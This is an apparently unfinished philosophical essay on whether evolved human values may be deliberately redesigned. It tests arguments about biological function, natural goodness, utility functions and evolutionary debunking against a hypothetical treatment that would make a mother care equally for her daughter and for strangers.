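# Changing Human Values on Purpose: Whether Evolved Values May Be Redesigned and How to Judge a Proposed Change

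## The argument that values without a purpose may be redesigned

Human values include desires, emotions and tendencies to approve or disapprove, such as the desire for food and company, love of one's children, and resentment of cheats. Natural selection, in which inherited traits spread because their bearers leave more offspring, helped to shape these values, and culture developed them further. Values with this history are called evolved values. Whether people may change them on purpose, and how to tell a good change from a bad one, are questions for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what value judgements mean and what could justify them.

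Parents, teachers and priests have always tried to alter what people want. The proposal at issue is more ambitious, since it treats human values as a whole as something that people could write down, improve and replace. One argument for it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection produced human values.
2. Selection has no purpose, so nobody had an end in view when these values came about.
3. To alter a thing that has no purpose is to betray no purpose.
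4. Therefore, if people agreed on a better specification of human values, they could adopt it.

A specification is a statement of what the new values would be, exact enough for someone to tell whether a given person has them.

The claim about origins needs some care. Symons (1990) holds in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that it spread because it did better than the alternatives, and that this advantage played a significant part in producing it. A value is not an adaptation merely because it is common today or goes with large families. In the discussion of a forum essay, *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, one contributor goes much further, claiming that human values have a well-understood source in evolution and that one description of them fits into a genome of about four gigabytes. That seems too strong. Two people with nearly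 identical genomes can grow up to hold opposite views about honour or about eating animals, and the lawgivers and parents who taught them those views did have purposes in mind. The argument for redesign is stronger for motives that owe little to teaching, such as the tendency to love one's own children more than other people's.

In the claim that selection has no purpose, "purpose" means an end that some agent had in mind when making or using a thing. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a screwdriver in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The designer pictured it turning a screw, a murderer may buy it as a weapon, and a child who picks it up afterwards may use it as a chisel. All of these ends are in people's minds, not in the screwdriver. A trait's biological function, by contrast, is the effect for which selection favoured it, and it requires no one's intention. Parental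 love can therefore have the function of keeping offspring alive without anyone ever having intended it to.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, questions some people's belief that evolution leads inexorably towards higher and more worthwhile forms of life. He describes scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation while worthwhile forms of life gradually disappear. If such scenarios are even possible, the fact that evolution has produced complex minds is poor evidence that it tends towards good outcomes.

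### A version from an internet forum

People do make this argument, though usually less neatly. A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and ethics, did so in a thread that opened on 11 December 2011, according to the mirror site GreaterWrong (2011). The commenter assumed that evolution had largely determined their own values, because those born with other values had lost the competition for resources and left no descendants. The main example was the fear of death. The commenter believed they had this fear because evolution had instilled it, and didn't consider that a reason to endorse it. They concluded that it was irrational to give inborn values much weight, and compared serving them with modern reasoning to using modern materials science to build a temple to Neptune for the benefit of shipping.

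Another participant accepted the evolutionary story but rejected the conclusion. This participant replied that the faculty people use to decide whether to follow their inborn values also evolved, so nobody escapes that heritage by discarding some of the values. The participant added that dropping certain inborn values can make a person's outlook more consistent, at least on the surface, but someone who drops too many ends up with a moral system that does not match how he or she behaves. On death, the participant compared two worlds that were equally good in every other respect, one with the participant alive and one without, and saw no reason to prefer the second.

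The first commenter went further than the four steps, which support only the conclusion that a person who changes her evolved values betrays nobody's purpose. The commenter claimed that a person who keeps those values and gives them weight is being irrational. The commenter also wrote that the world "wants" brilliant and active minds and that people should reverse-engineer nature's purposes. Anyone who accepts that selection has no purpose cannot mean this literally. Without the metaphor, the commenter was only expressing a preference for new minds over old frozen ones (the subject had been cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them). That preference may be a good one, but it needs a defence like any other.

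### Why people do not pursue fitness

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, as people usually want the pleasure of a friend's company. An instrumental value is something a person wants for what it leads to, as most people want money.

Yudkowsky, following John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, holds that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited rather than aim at fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes). Evolved values are therefore not all means to the single end of reproduction. His example is the taste for sugar. Fifty thousand years ago, he says, sugar and fat were the scarcest and most critical foods, and people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, yet the taste has not changed, and ice cream offers more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the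 ancestral environment. A person deliberately trying to spread her genes would not eat a cookie unless she was starving.

LessWrong's reference page *Adaptation executors* gives a simple test of the difference. If taste buds tracked fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They do not, because selection works too slowly to have adapted our tastes to such a recent change in diet.

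In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky allows that a creature could in principle want only descendants and work out everything else by reasoning, but he thinks evolution is far too crude a process to have built one. Evolution instead built creatures with many separate wants, each of which had correlated with reproduction in the past. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, he writes that evolution's one simple criterion "shattered into a thousand values".

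So a desire can have a biological function and still be a final value for the person who has it. A mother who learns why selection favoured parental love does not start loving her daughter as a means to grandchildren, and she would be mistaken to try. *Fake Utility Functions*, also by Yudkowsky, contains a comic version of this mistake, in which someone who wants both sex and bananas decides that sex is good only when it leads to bananas. Such a rule needs endless patches because it leaves out what was generating the person's choices. People who hope to improve human values therefore can't assume that learning a value's function reveals a deeper goal of the person's own that could be used to correct it.

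### Values described as a utility function

People who talk of redesigning values often describe the thing to be redesigned as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's consistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how the numbers arise with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that much. To find out how far apart the options are, one offers her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes and asks what chance of Cardiff would make the lottery exactly as good, to her, as a certain trip to Bangkok. Say that her answer is 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, then Bangkok must get

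(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply each number by four and add one, Amsterdam is at 1, Cardiff at 5 and Bangkok at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers represent the same preferences. Preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of scale and zero point, just as the same temperature can be written as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. One person's numbers therefore can't be compared with another's. Two travellers could both answer 3/4 even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities and Cardiff least.

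It also follows that utility represents an agent's preferences and is not itself something she wants as much of as possible. Arbital's wiki article *Utility function* describes an agent who assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. If all three numbers were doubled, she would make the same choices. She wants chocolate, and the 8 only represents how strongly she pursues it relative to the other options. A promise that new values would give someone "more utility" is therefore not definite unless it names the preferences that would change.

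Suppose doctors could offer a safe, reversible treatment that makes a person care about strangers as much as about her own family. Call it the impartiality treatment. It is a useful test case because partiality towards one's family is plausibly an evolved value, and many people admire impartial concern. A mother faces three possible outcomes for two sick children, her daughter and a stranger's child: neither recovers, the stranger's child recovers, or her daughter recovers. The numbers below are made up.

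| Outcome | Before | After | After, on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither child recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger's child recovers | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Her daughter recovers | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Before the treatment, she would give up the certain recovery of the stranger's child for any chance above one in a hundred of saving her daughter. Afterwards, she is indifferent between the two recoveries. The last two columns represent the same preferences, since the values in one are a hundredth of those in the other, but they could describe very different changes. In the first, she has come to love strangers as she loved her daughter. In the second, she has come to feel as little for her daughter as she used to feel for strangers. Her preferences among these three outcomes can't show which change happened, but a wider set of outcomes could, for example one that included losing all her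 savings. If she would still give up her savings to save either child, her concern for strangers has risen; if she would give them up for neither, her concern for her daughter has collapsed. A specification that demanded only equal concern would allow either change.

### How far people fit the model

People have utility functions only approximately. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Real preferences often fail some of these conditions, such as completeness, which requires that a person can compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of losing the pyramids of Giza or losing the giant panda, and many people could not say which they would prefer. Reflection sometimes settles such a question, but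 sometimes it could settle it in several ways or not at all.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The same article describes a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. She starts with stamp A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has her original stamp back but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Many philosophers conclude that circular preferences are irrational. Incomplete preferences have more defenders, who see nothing irrational in having no view about pyramids and pandas.

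*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, another LessWrong essay, says that a utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but it would be extremely complex, and other models may do the job with fewer misleading assumptions. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky likewise warns against expecting to compress human morality into a simple formula.

The vocabulary is still useful, but a redesign that gave a person a complete utility function would add preferences where she had none as well as replace old ones. For example, the mother may never have had a settled view on whether to cure her daughter's mild asthma or save the sight of ten strangers. The impartiality treatment would give her one, in this case without overruling anything she previously valued.

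### Whether values can, may and should be changed

The argument's conclusion is that people "could" adopt a better specification, but "could" conflates three questions: whether changing a value is possible, whether it is permissible, and whether there is good reason to do it.

Whether a value can be changed is a question of evidence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about taste buds, one reader reports chewing M&Ms and spitting them out for fifteen minutes a day, three days in a row, and then not much liking chocolate for more than a year. This is one person's unchecked recollection about a taste, and it shows very little about whether anyone could alter how much a mother cares about her daughter. Whether a change is permissible is a separate question, since people can do many things that would wrong somebody. Even a change that wrongs nobody may still be a bad idea. Yudkowsky writes that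 he likes chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would happily see someone redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. Another reader objected that this would mean redesigning things to fit a theory that might turn out to be wrong. That objection is about whether altering his own biochemistry would be wise, not whether he has a right to do it.

The impartiality case assumes a treatment that works, so the change is possible by stipulation. The premises about selection and purpose bear on whether the change is permissible. At most, they remove one possible objection, that the mother would be defeating the purpose of her love for her daughter. Whether she should accept the treatment depends on whether impartial concern is better than what she has now, and the argument assumes this "better specification" without establishing it.

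## Whether the absence of a purpose permits a change

One premise of the argument for redesign is that human values have no purpose that a change could violate. Someone who wants to keep those values could reply that a mother's love for her daughter does have a purpose, which is to keep a helpless child alive. Biologists similarly describe the heart as an organ for pumping blood and call a heart that cannot pump defective, so it seems that an organ nobody designed can still fail to do what it is supposed to do. If evolved values can fail in the same way, a treatment that weakened parental love might be a kind of damage.

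### Functions without intentions

Many philosophers explain such talk with the selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait exists. Larry Wright gave an early version in "Functions" (1973), proposing that X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Karen Neander tied the idea to natural selection. On her version, a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to favour traits of that type in the organism's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. Ruth Millikan stressed that a function depends on history, not on how often it is successfully performed. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though nearly all sperm fail to do it.

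None of this requires a designer. Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* (2007) gives the example of the rattlesnake's rattle. The biologist George Williams complained that many people think the rattle exists for their own benefit. A hiker may well be glad of the warning, but genes for better rattles spread because rattles helped the snakes, perhaps by making predators wary or by drawing attacks away from the head.

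The account does supply a standard. A mother who felt nothing for her newborn might have a malfunctioning mechanism, just as a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning. But the standard measures only whether a trait does what earlier copies of it did, not whether the person is living badly. A couple who use contraception stop their sexual desire from having the effect for which selection favoured it, and few people would conclude that something is wrong with them. A trait can also work perfectly and do terrible things. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. Yudkowsky observes that anaesthetising the prey as well would take the wasp almost no extra effort, but genes for doing so would not spread any faster, so selection would not favour them.

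Some philosophers nevertheless try to derive an end for the whole creature from the functions of its traits. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* (2009), argues that what benefits an organism's fitness is, in effect, what has intrinsic value for that organism. He thinks this is less selfish than it sounds because selection itself extends this value to others, for instance through kin selection, which favours helping relatives who carry the same genes. In humans, he argues, cultural selection extends it further, until every other person is, at least in a certain respect, of value to each of us. If he is right, human values do have a natural end, and that end might even support something like the impartiality treatment.

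The weak point is the first step, from fitness to value. In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky asks why anyone would bother to maximise their genetic fitness if morality did not require it. Most people can imagine pulling a child off a train track even if nobody could give them a justification, but hardly anyone can imagine making as many egg or sperm donations as possible without one, and it is hard to say whom the donations would help. Felis needs a reason to think that a person indifferent to her own fitness is missing something valuable to *her*, and the fact that selection favoured fit ancestors is not one.

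### Natural goodness and the reasoning wolf

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) and Michael Thompson's "The Representation of Life" (1995) pose a more serious challenge to the premise, without relying on natural selection. Both revive Aristotle's idea that a living thing can be good or defective as a member of its kind.

Thompson begins with sentences that describe a species, such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence describes how mayflies live. It is true even though most mayflies die before they breed, so it cannot be a statistical claim, and it does not report anybody's intentions. Yet it allows us to say that a mayfly which cannot breed is defective in that respect. Foot applies the same reasoning to behaviour. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt has something wrong with it, just as an oak with shallow roots does. She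 extends the reasoning to people. Human beings depend on being able to bind one another by promises, so someone who breaks a promise whenever it suits him is a defective human being, whatever he wants.

Foot distinguishes this from biological function. Calling a feature an adaptation makes a claim about the history of the species, whereas she is interested in the part the feature plays in the lives its members lead now. The premise that selection has no purpose therefore doesn't affect her view. A post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky. It argues that reasoning has to start from some assumptions, and that human nature provides them in ethics because morality makes sense only for beings of a certain kind, with certain goals and needs.

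Someone who holds this view has a strong case against the impartiality treatment. Human children are helpless for years and grow up in the care of particular people devoted to them. A mother who cared no more for her own child than for any other would lack something that human life depends on, and she would be defective in Foot's sense even if she was delighted with the change.

John McDowell replies in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. An ordinary wolf hunts with the pack because that is what wolves do. The reasoning wolf can think of alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and still taking its share of the meat, so it can ask why it should hunt with the pack. Telling it that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer the question, because it can agree that wolves in general need this and still wonder what that has to do with its own decision.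 Descriptions of a species don't automatically apply to each of its members. For example, human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it doesn't follow that a particular person has thirty-two.

Foot answers that the standard covers reasoning as well as behaviour. Human beings who reason well treat having made a promise as a reason to act. Someone who accepts this and still asks why she should keep her word is asking for a reason when there are no more to give. That seems right about a person who already accepts that the human way of life determines what counts as good reasoning. But the wolf is questioning exactly this, so Foot's answer will not persuade it.

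McDowell does not conclude that the wolf should start cheating, or that people may do as they like. He thinks a moral upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them recognise reasons they would otherwise have missed. They can question any of those reasons, but they do so with habits of thought that came from the same upbringing. On his view, facts about human nature limit what a sensible upbringing could be but do not determine the outcome.

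What the wolf shows, I think it fair to say of McDowell's example, is that a natural norm cannot settle the matter alone.

The facts behind the norm still matter. If no wolf hunted, the pack would have no meat to share. If every parent became impartial, many children might lose the devoted care they need. Anyone who cares about children has reason to worry about that, whether or not she accepts Foot's theory.

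The theory also has trouble with large enough changes. It judges individuals by the way of life of their kind, so the first mother to take the treatment can count as defective. But if everyone took it and raised their children differently from then on, the human way of life would have changed, and a mother who still favoured her own daughter might count as defective instead.

### What follows if values have no purpose

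Even if human values have no purpose or natural end that settles how people should live, it does not follow that people may change them. David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved without explanation from claims about what *is* the case to claims about what *ought* to be. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Such premises cannot establish what anyone may do either.

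The argument for redesign needs another premise to get from "this change betrays no purpose" to "this change is permissible". The most obvious one, that people may do anything that betrays no purpose, is false. It is wrong to torture a hedgehog, even though nobody designed hedgehogs for anything. Having a purpose does not protect a thing from change either. Someone who melts down a thumbscrew defeats its maker's purpose but does nothing wrong.

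If having a purpose protected a value from being changed, the results would be strange. A father who teaches his sons to avenge every insult has a purpose, so their vengefulness would be better protected than a mother's untaught love for her daughter. Deliberately redesigned values would also have a purpose, so changing them would be harder to justify than changing the evolved values they replaced, even if the new values turned out to be much worse.

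Some thinkers have tried to close Hume's gap by arguing that the world has value in itself and that human values emerge from it as life evolves. The philosopher Michael Ruse, writing in The New Atlantis, describes this tradition, which includes Herbert Spencer, Julian Huxley and E. O. Wilson, and tests its view against his own reactions. He would be the first to protest if a mining company ripped the tops off the mountains around Stellenbosch in South Africa, but he doubts that he would care about one more ugly factory in Gary, Indiana. He takes this to suggest that he is reading his values into the world instead of finding them there. The test is not decisive, because a believer in natural value could say that the mountains have more of it than Gary.

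Felis hopes to bridge the gap himself, but he gives a clearer illustration of why this is hard. Experiments suggest that monkeys, dogs and chimpanzees react badly to unfair treatment, and a dislike of unfairness may well be a product of natural selection. This does not show that fairness is good. Researchers ran the experiments because they already valued fairness, so treating the results as evidence of its value would be circular. Felis adds that we need a standard to call one state of affairs better than another. If the standard were simply the world as it is, the world would always be exactly as it ought to be.

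The lack of a purpose therefore removes one objection to changing human values but gives no reason to change them, since keeping them betrays no purpose either. The LessWrong commenter who thought it irrational to give inborn values much weight needed another reason for discarding them. If the lack of a purpose were such a reason, it would equally support a treatment that made the mother care about nobody and one that made her care about everybody. To choose between them, she needs a standard, such as how much suffering each would prevent, and she cannot learn which standard to use from the history of her values.

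### Resisting what selection produced

Two famous defenders of Darwin thought that people should actively resist what selection had produced. One was T. H. Huxley, who argued for this in a public lecture at Oxford in 1893. Philosophy Now's *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* explains that he was responding to Spencer's harsh individualism. Huxley held that laws and moral rules exist to curb the "cosmic process", and that a society progresses ethically by combating that process, not by imitating it or running away from it. According to Goslee's *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, Huxley at first saw evolution and social progress as converging. As he came to regard the cosmic process as alien to human welfare, he found moral agency more essential but also harder to explain.

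Richard Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that only humans can rebel against the "selfish replicators", meaning genes and their cultural counterparts. He later gave contraception as an everyday example of defying one's genes. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* quotes a passage that helps explain why Dawkins did not want to take nature as a guide. Dawkins says that in the minute it takes him to write a sentence, thousands of animals are being eaten alive or dying of hunger and disease.

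Huxley mainly rejected the struggle for existence as a model for society, while Dawkins rejected the spread of genes as a goal for individuals. We cannot tell from either position which human motives to resist. Sympathy for suffering animals probably owes as much to evolution as cruelty does, so a person who opposed everything that selection produced would have to oppose the sympathy that made her want to resist.

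Yudkowsky argues in *Rebelling Within Nature* (2008) that people who rebel against their own nature are still acting in accordance with it, because there is no other way to rebel. He developed the argument a few days later in *Could Anything Be Right?*, which describes a mistake he had made when he was younger. He had decided that he could not trust anything evolution had built into him and therefore knew nothing about morality. He hoped that a sufficiently intelligent mind, starting with no moral assumptions, would work out the truth.

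He came to think this was incoherent. Someone who discards every faculty evolution gave her discards her whole brain, including whatever could recognise a good moral argument. She also loses her grounds for distrusting evolution as a source of morality, because that distrust came from her existing moral intuitions. And if she has no idea what would count as right or how to find out, it is unclear what she means by "right".

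The argument is easy to overstate. John Stuart Mill pointed out in his essay "Nature" (1874) that the word "nature" has two senses. In the first, nature is everything that happens, so people cannot avoid following it. In the second, it is only what happens without human interference, so people go against it whenever they build a bridge or treat a disease. Any rebellion is natural in the first sense, but that doesn't show whether it is a good idea.

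Yudkowsky's argument therefore rules out revising values by judging them all at once without relying on any of them, but it allows ordinary revision. He compares ordinary revision to science, where a researcher may change even her view of what counts as evidence, provided that she starts with some sense of which arguments should persuade her. One reader of the essay compares morality to a ship that the crew must repair while it is sailing. They can replace any plank, and should never fully trust even a new one, but they cannot replace all the planks at once.

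In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published *Rebelling Within Nature*, one reader argued that people have deeper and shallower goals, and that apparent rebellion is only a deeper goal overriding a shallower one. Yudkowsky saw no such ranking. As far as he could tell, the whole person judges each part, and every part carries some weight in that judgment. If the mother's belief in fairness is deeper than her partiality, the conflict between them may already be settled. If Yudkowsky is right, her love for her daughter also counts in deciding whether that love should change.

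Another commenter raised a harder problem by asking what can justify or disqualify a moral principle if its source does neither, and answered "nothing". Yudkowsky can reply that a person's other values and factual knowledge can, as when someone gives up a taste for revenge after seeing what it does to families. But a reader of *Could Anything Be Right?* objected that the intuitions Yudkowsky starts from merely happen to be in people's DNA, and so may be as arbitrary as a commandment carved on a stone tablet. The ship comparison does not answer this objection, because it explains how the crew can make repairs but not whether they are sailing in the right direction. Whether a value's evolutionary origin gives people a reason to distrust it is a separate question.

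Knowing where a feeling came from may not even show what needs to change. Yudkowsky once regarded teenage psychology as a distortion he should correct for. He later attributed this psychology to the brains of physically adult people interpreting ten more years of school as low status in a tribe, which leads them to plot rebellion. A commenter asked whether he had considered that the feelings might be fine and the society distorted. Both could accept the same evolutionary story and still disagree about whether to change the teenager or the school.

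### The impartiality treatment

Suppose the mother is considering the treatment because she once insisted that a hospital doctor see her daughter first, and a sicker child had to wait. She is now ashamed of this. Her shame draws on a sense of fairness and on sympathy for the other child, both of which probably have an evolutionary history, as her partiality does. This doesn't make her self-criticism hypocritical or confused, but she cannot dismiss her love for her daughter as a mere product of selection while treating her sense of fairness as if it came from somewhere else.

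Ruse would favor partiality. He quotes Hume's view that affection is naturally strongest for one's own children, weaker for more distant relatives and weakest for strangers, and that our sense of duty follows the same order. Ruse argues that a Darwinian approach supports stronger obligations to family, against Peter Singer, who he says believes we have equal obligations to everyone. He also mentions Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who devotes herself to a distant African tribe while neglecting her own daughter.

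But Ruse accepts that if human nature were different, ethics would be different. He cites Darwin's example of people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, among whom unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If everyone took the impartiality treatment, human nature would change, and by Ruse's reasoning the stronger duty to family could disappear. His theory can describe people's obligations before and after the treatment, but it doesn't help the mother decide whether to move from one set to the other.

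She has to decide by asking what the treatment would do and whom it would affect, most obviously her daughter. If it worked by lowering the mother's concern for her daughter, the girl could fairly complain that her mother had let her down, and the mother could not defend herself by saying that natural selection has no purpose.

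## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a value judgement is unjustified because selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. For example, a mother may believe that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's. If selection would have given her that belief even if it were false, the fact that she holds it seems a poor reason to trust it.

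Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery removes your grounds for the belief but doesn't show that it is false, because it could still be true by coincidence.

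Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, identifies two premises that such arguments share. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth, any more than flipping a coin would. The causal premise also requires that no better process explains the belief. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first drew Marx to those views, it would not discredit them if he later found good reasons for them and held them for those reasons.

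### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) applies this reasoning to all values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against value realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes.

She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. An animal that took kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young, so it would not pass on that tendency. People in most times and places think they should stay alive, return favours and do more for their own children than for strangers, as we would expect if selection had shaped their judgements.

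Street thinks selection worked directly on simple tendencies rather than on moral opinions, which nobody inherits. Examples are the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to her infant demands a response. Such tendencies are much older than language. They influence people's judgements without dictating them, since a person can notice a tendency and fight it. But Street argues that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been too. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that circumstances sometimes demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not have held it against them. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and rests her argument on the general outline.

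The realist has to say how this influence relates to the truth about value, and one possible answer is that it doesn't. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Selection could likewise have pushed people towards true judgements by chance, but given how many value judgements are possible, that would be an extraordinary coincidence. Without it, most of what people believe about value is probably wrong.

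The alternative is to say that selection tracked the truth. Derek Parfit, a leading realist, suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On this account, parents who saw that they ought to care for their children did better because they were right. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with the rival hypothesis that parents who judged that they should care for their children did so, and therefore more of their children survived.

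The rival hypothesis is simpler, because it doesn't require independent truths about value. It also explains more clearly how the judgement helped. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal avoid physical harm, but a truth about what is good poses no such danger, so the realist has to explain why perceiving one would be useful. Finally, the rival hypothesis covers cases that the realist's does not. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Selection for helping relatives and likely cooperators could explain this, but someone who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth.

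The first of the realist's two possible answers implies that we know little about what is valuable, and the second relies on weak evolutionary biology. Street concludes that we should reject realism and hold that value depends on people's attitudes. Kahane adds that debunking arguments work only against realists. If there are no independent facts about value, selection cannot have led people away from them. A mother who believes there are no such facts can accept the whole evolutionary story without losing any justification for putting her daughter first.

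### Whether reflection can correct the course

A realist might say that centuries of reflection have corrected for the influence of selection, as a sailor with a compass can correct for the wind. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people test a value judgement by comparing it with their other value judgements, which selection also influenced. If most of the judgements they started with were mistaken, they have been testing mistakes against other mistakes. Making their views consistent is not enough to correct these mistakes, because someone who believes both that outsiders matter less and that everyone's suffering matters equally can become consistent by giving up either belief.

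Street assumes in her reply that reflection can draw only on other value judgements of the same doubtful origin. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, deny this. They follow Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian (utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally). In their view, reason can directly grasp the principle of universal benevolence, that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. Natural selection is unlikely to favour this belief, since helping strangers at one's own expense usually reduces fitness.

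They argue that people can grasp it because reasoning comes as a package. Our ancestors needed reasoning to solve practical problems, and the same ability lets people do advanced physics and recognise moral truths, though neither helped our ancestors survive.

Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that if belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful general ability, this already explains the belief, and we don't need to add that people hold it because it is true. The by-product explanation could explain how people *might* have acquired an ability to grasp moral truths, but it does not show that they did.

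The comparison with mathematics does not remove the difficulty. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a later reply to their critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out that a capacity for mathematics would have helped our ancestors survive only if it tracked the truth, whereas holding only true moral principles gave no such advantage. They use this point against a defender of egoism, but it means that their own principle also lacks the kind of support that arithmetic has. They need a reason to think that an ability that proved reliable about quantities is also reliable about what people owe to strangers.

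### The case against partiality alone

If their account of reason is correct, however, debunking can discredit some value judgements and spare others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use selective debunking to resolve a problem that Sidgwick could not. He thought it equally rational to aim at one's own good and at the good of everyone, and found no way to choose when the two conflicted. They argue that natural selection explains people's concern for themselves and their relatives but not the principle of universal benevolence, so debunking undermines only the concern. In the mother's case, this would discredit the belief that she owes her daughter more, but not the belief that the two sick children matter equally.

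Roger Crisp replied that selection would favour neither egoism nor impartiality but something closer to altruism towards kin. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for a brother but would do so for two brothers or eight cousins. A full brother shares on average half of one's genes and a first cousin an eighth, so

2 × 1/2 = 8 × 1/8 = 1,

and his genes would break even. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that egoism is not exactly what selection would produce, but they point out that pursuing one's own interests normally increases fitness while impartial help for strangers normally reduces it. Crisp's objection may help the egoist. It doesn't help the mother, because partiality towards one's own children is very close to what kin selection predicts.

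*Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (Hooker 2016) defends some of common-sense morality against evolutionary debunking. One example is the intuition that, other things being equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Selection would not favour that choice. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the intuition follows from universal benevolence, which always supports giving the larger benefit. If Hooker added that the old relative should come before a stranger who would benefit even more, they would suspect a different bias, because people learn morality from their parents and elders, who gain from a rule that favours relatives.

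### Why debunking tends to spread

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their claims about what evolution can explain but argues that their argument still defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires giving equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply it, the mother needs another belief, such as that suffering is bad. That belief has an even more obvious evolutionary explanation than partiality does. Street observes that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the mother's partiality, it also discredits her belief that the stranger's child is better off without pain, and then she has no reason to help either child.

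Kahane argues that selection cannot explain partiality without also explaining the view that pain is bad. Selection could not have favoured concern for one's own good, or one's children's good, in the abstract. It had to favour that concern together with some view of what that good was, which surely included avoiding pain and death.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this, saying that if every theory of well-being were open to debunking, none would be at a disadvantage and the debate could continue as before. Kahane answers with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great in any way, rather than resume their debate. Some theories of well-being might escape debunking, such as those that identify the good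 life with ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God, but few utilitarians would welcome these.

Kahane's earlier paper raises another doubt about using reason to extend an evolved concern. A critic could tell a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Likewise, if an evolutionary origin discredits a parent's concern for her own child, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it.

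The psychologist Joshua Greene asks whether people can comfortably ignore distant children merely because, through an accident of evolution, those children don't stir their emotions. Kahane replies that people could remove the inconsistency by caring about all children or by caring about none. The impartiality treatment could likewise make the mother care more about strangers or less about her daughter, and debunking her partiality gives no reason to prefer the first.

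A post on the economics blog Econlib (2014) similarly objects that selection also favours the belief that a happy life is better than death or suffering, and that only a moral nihilist would abandon that belief because of its origin. It recommends responding to evolved bias by calmly reviewing the suspect beliefs and keeping those that still seem right. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing how to live, but a realist needs to explain why the review should be more trustworthy than the beliefs under review.

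### Replies that would spare partiality as well

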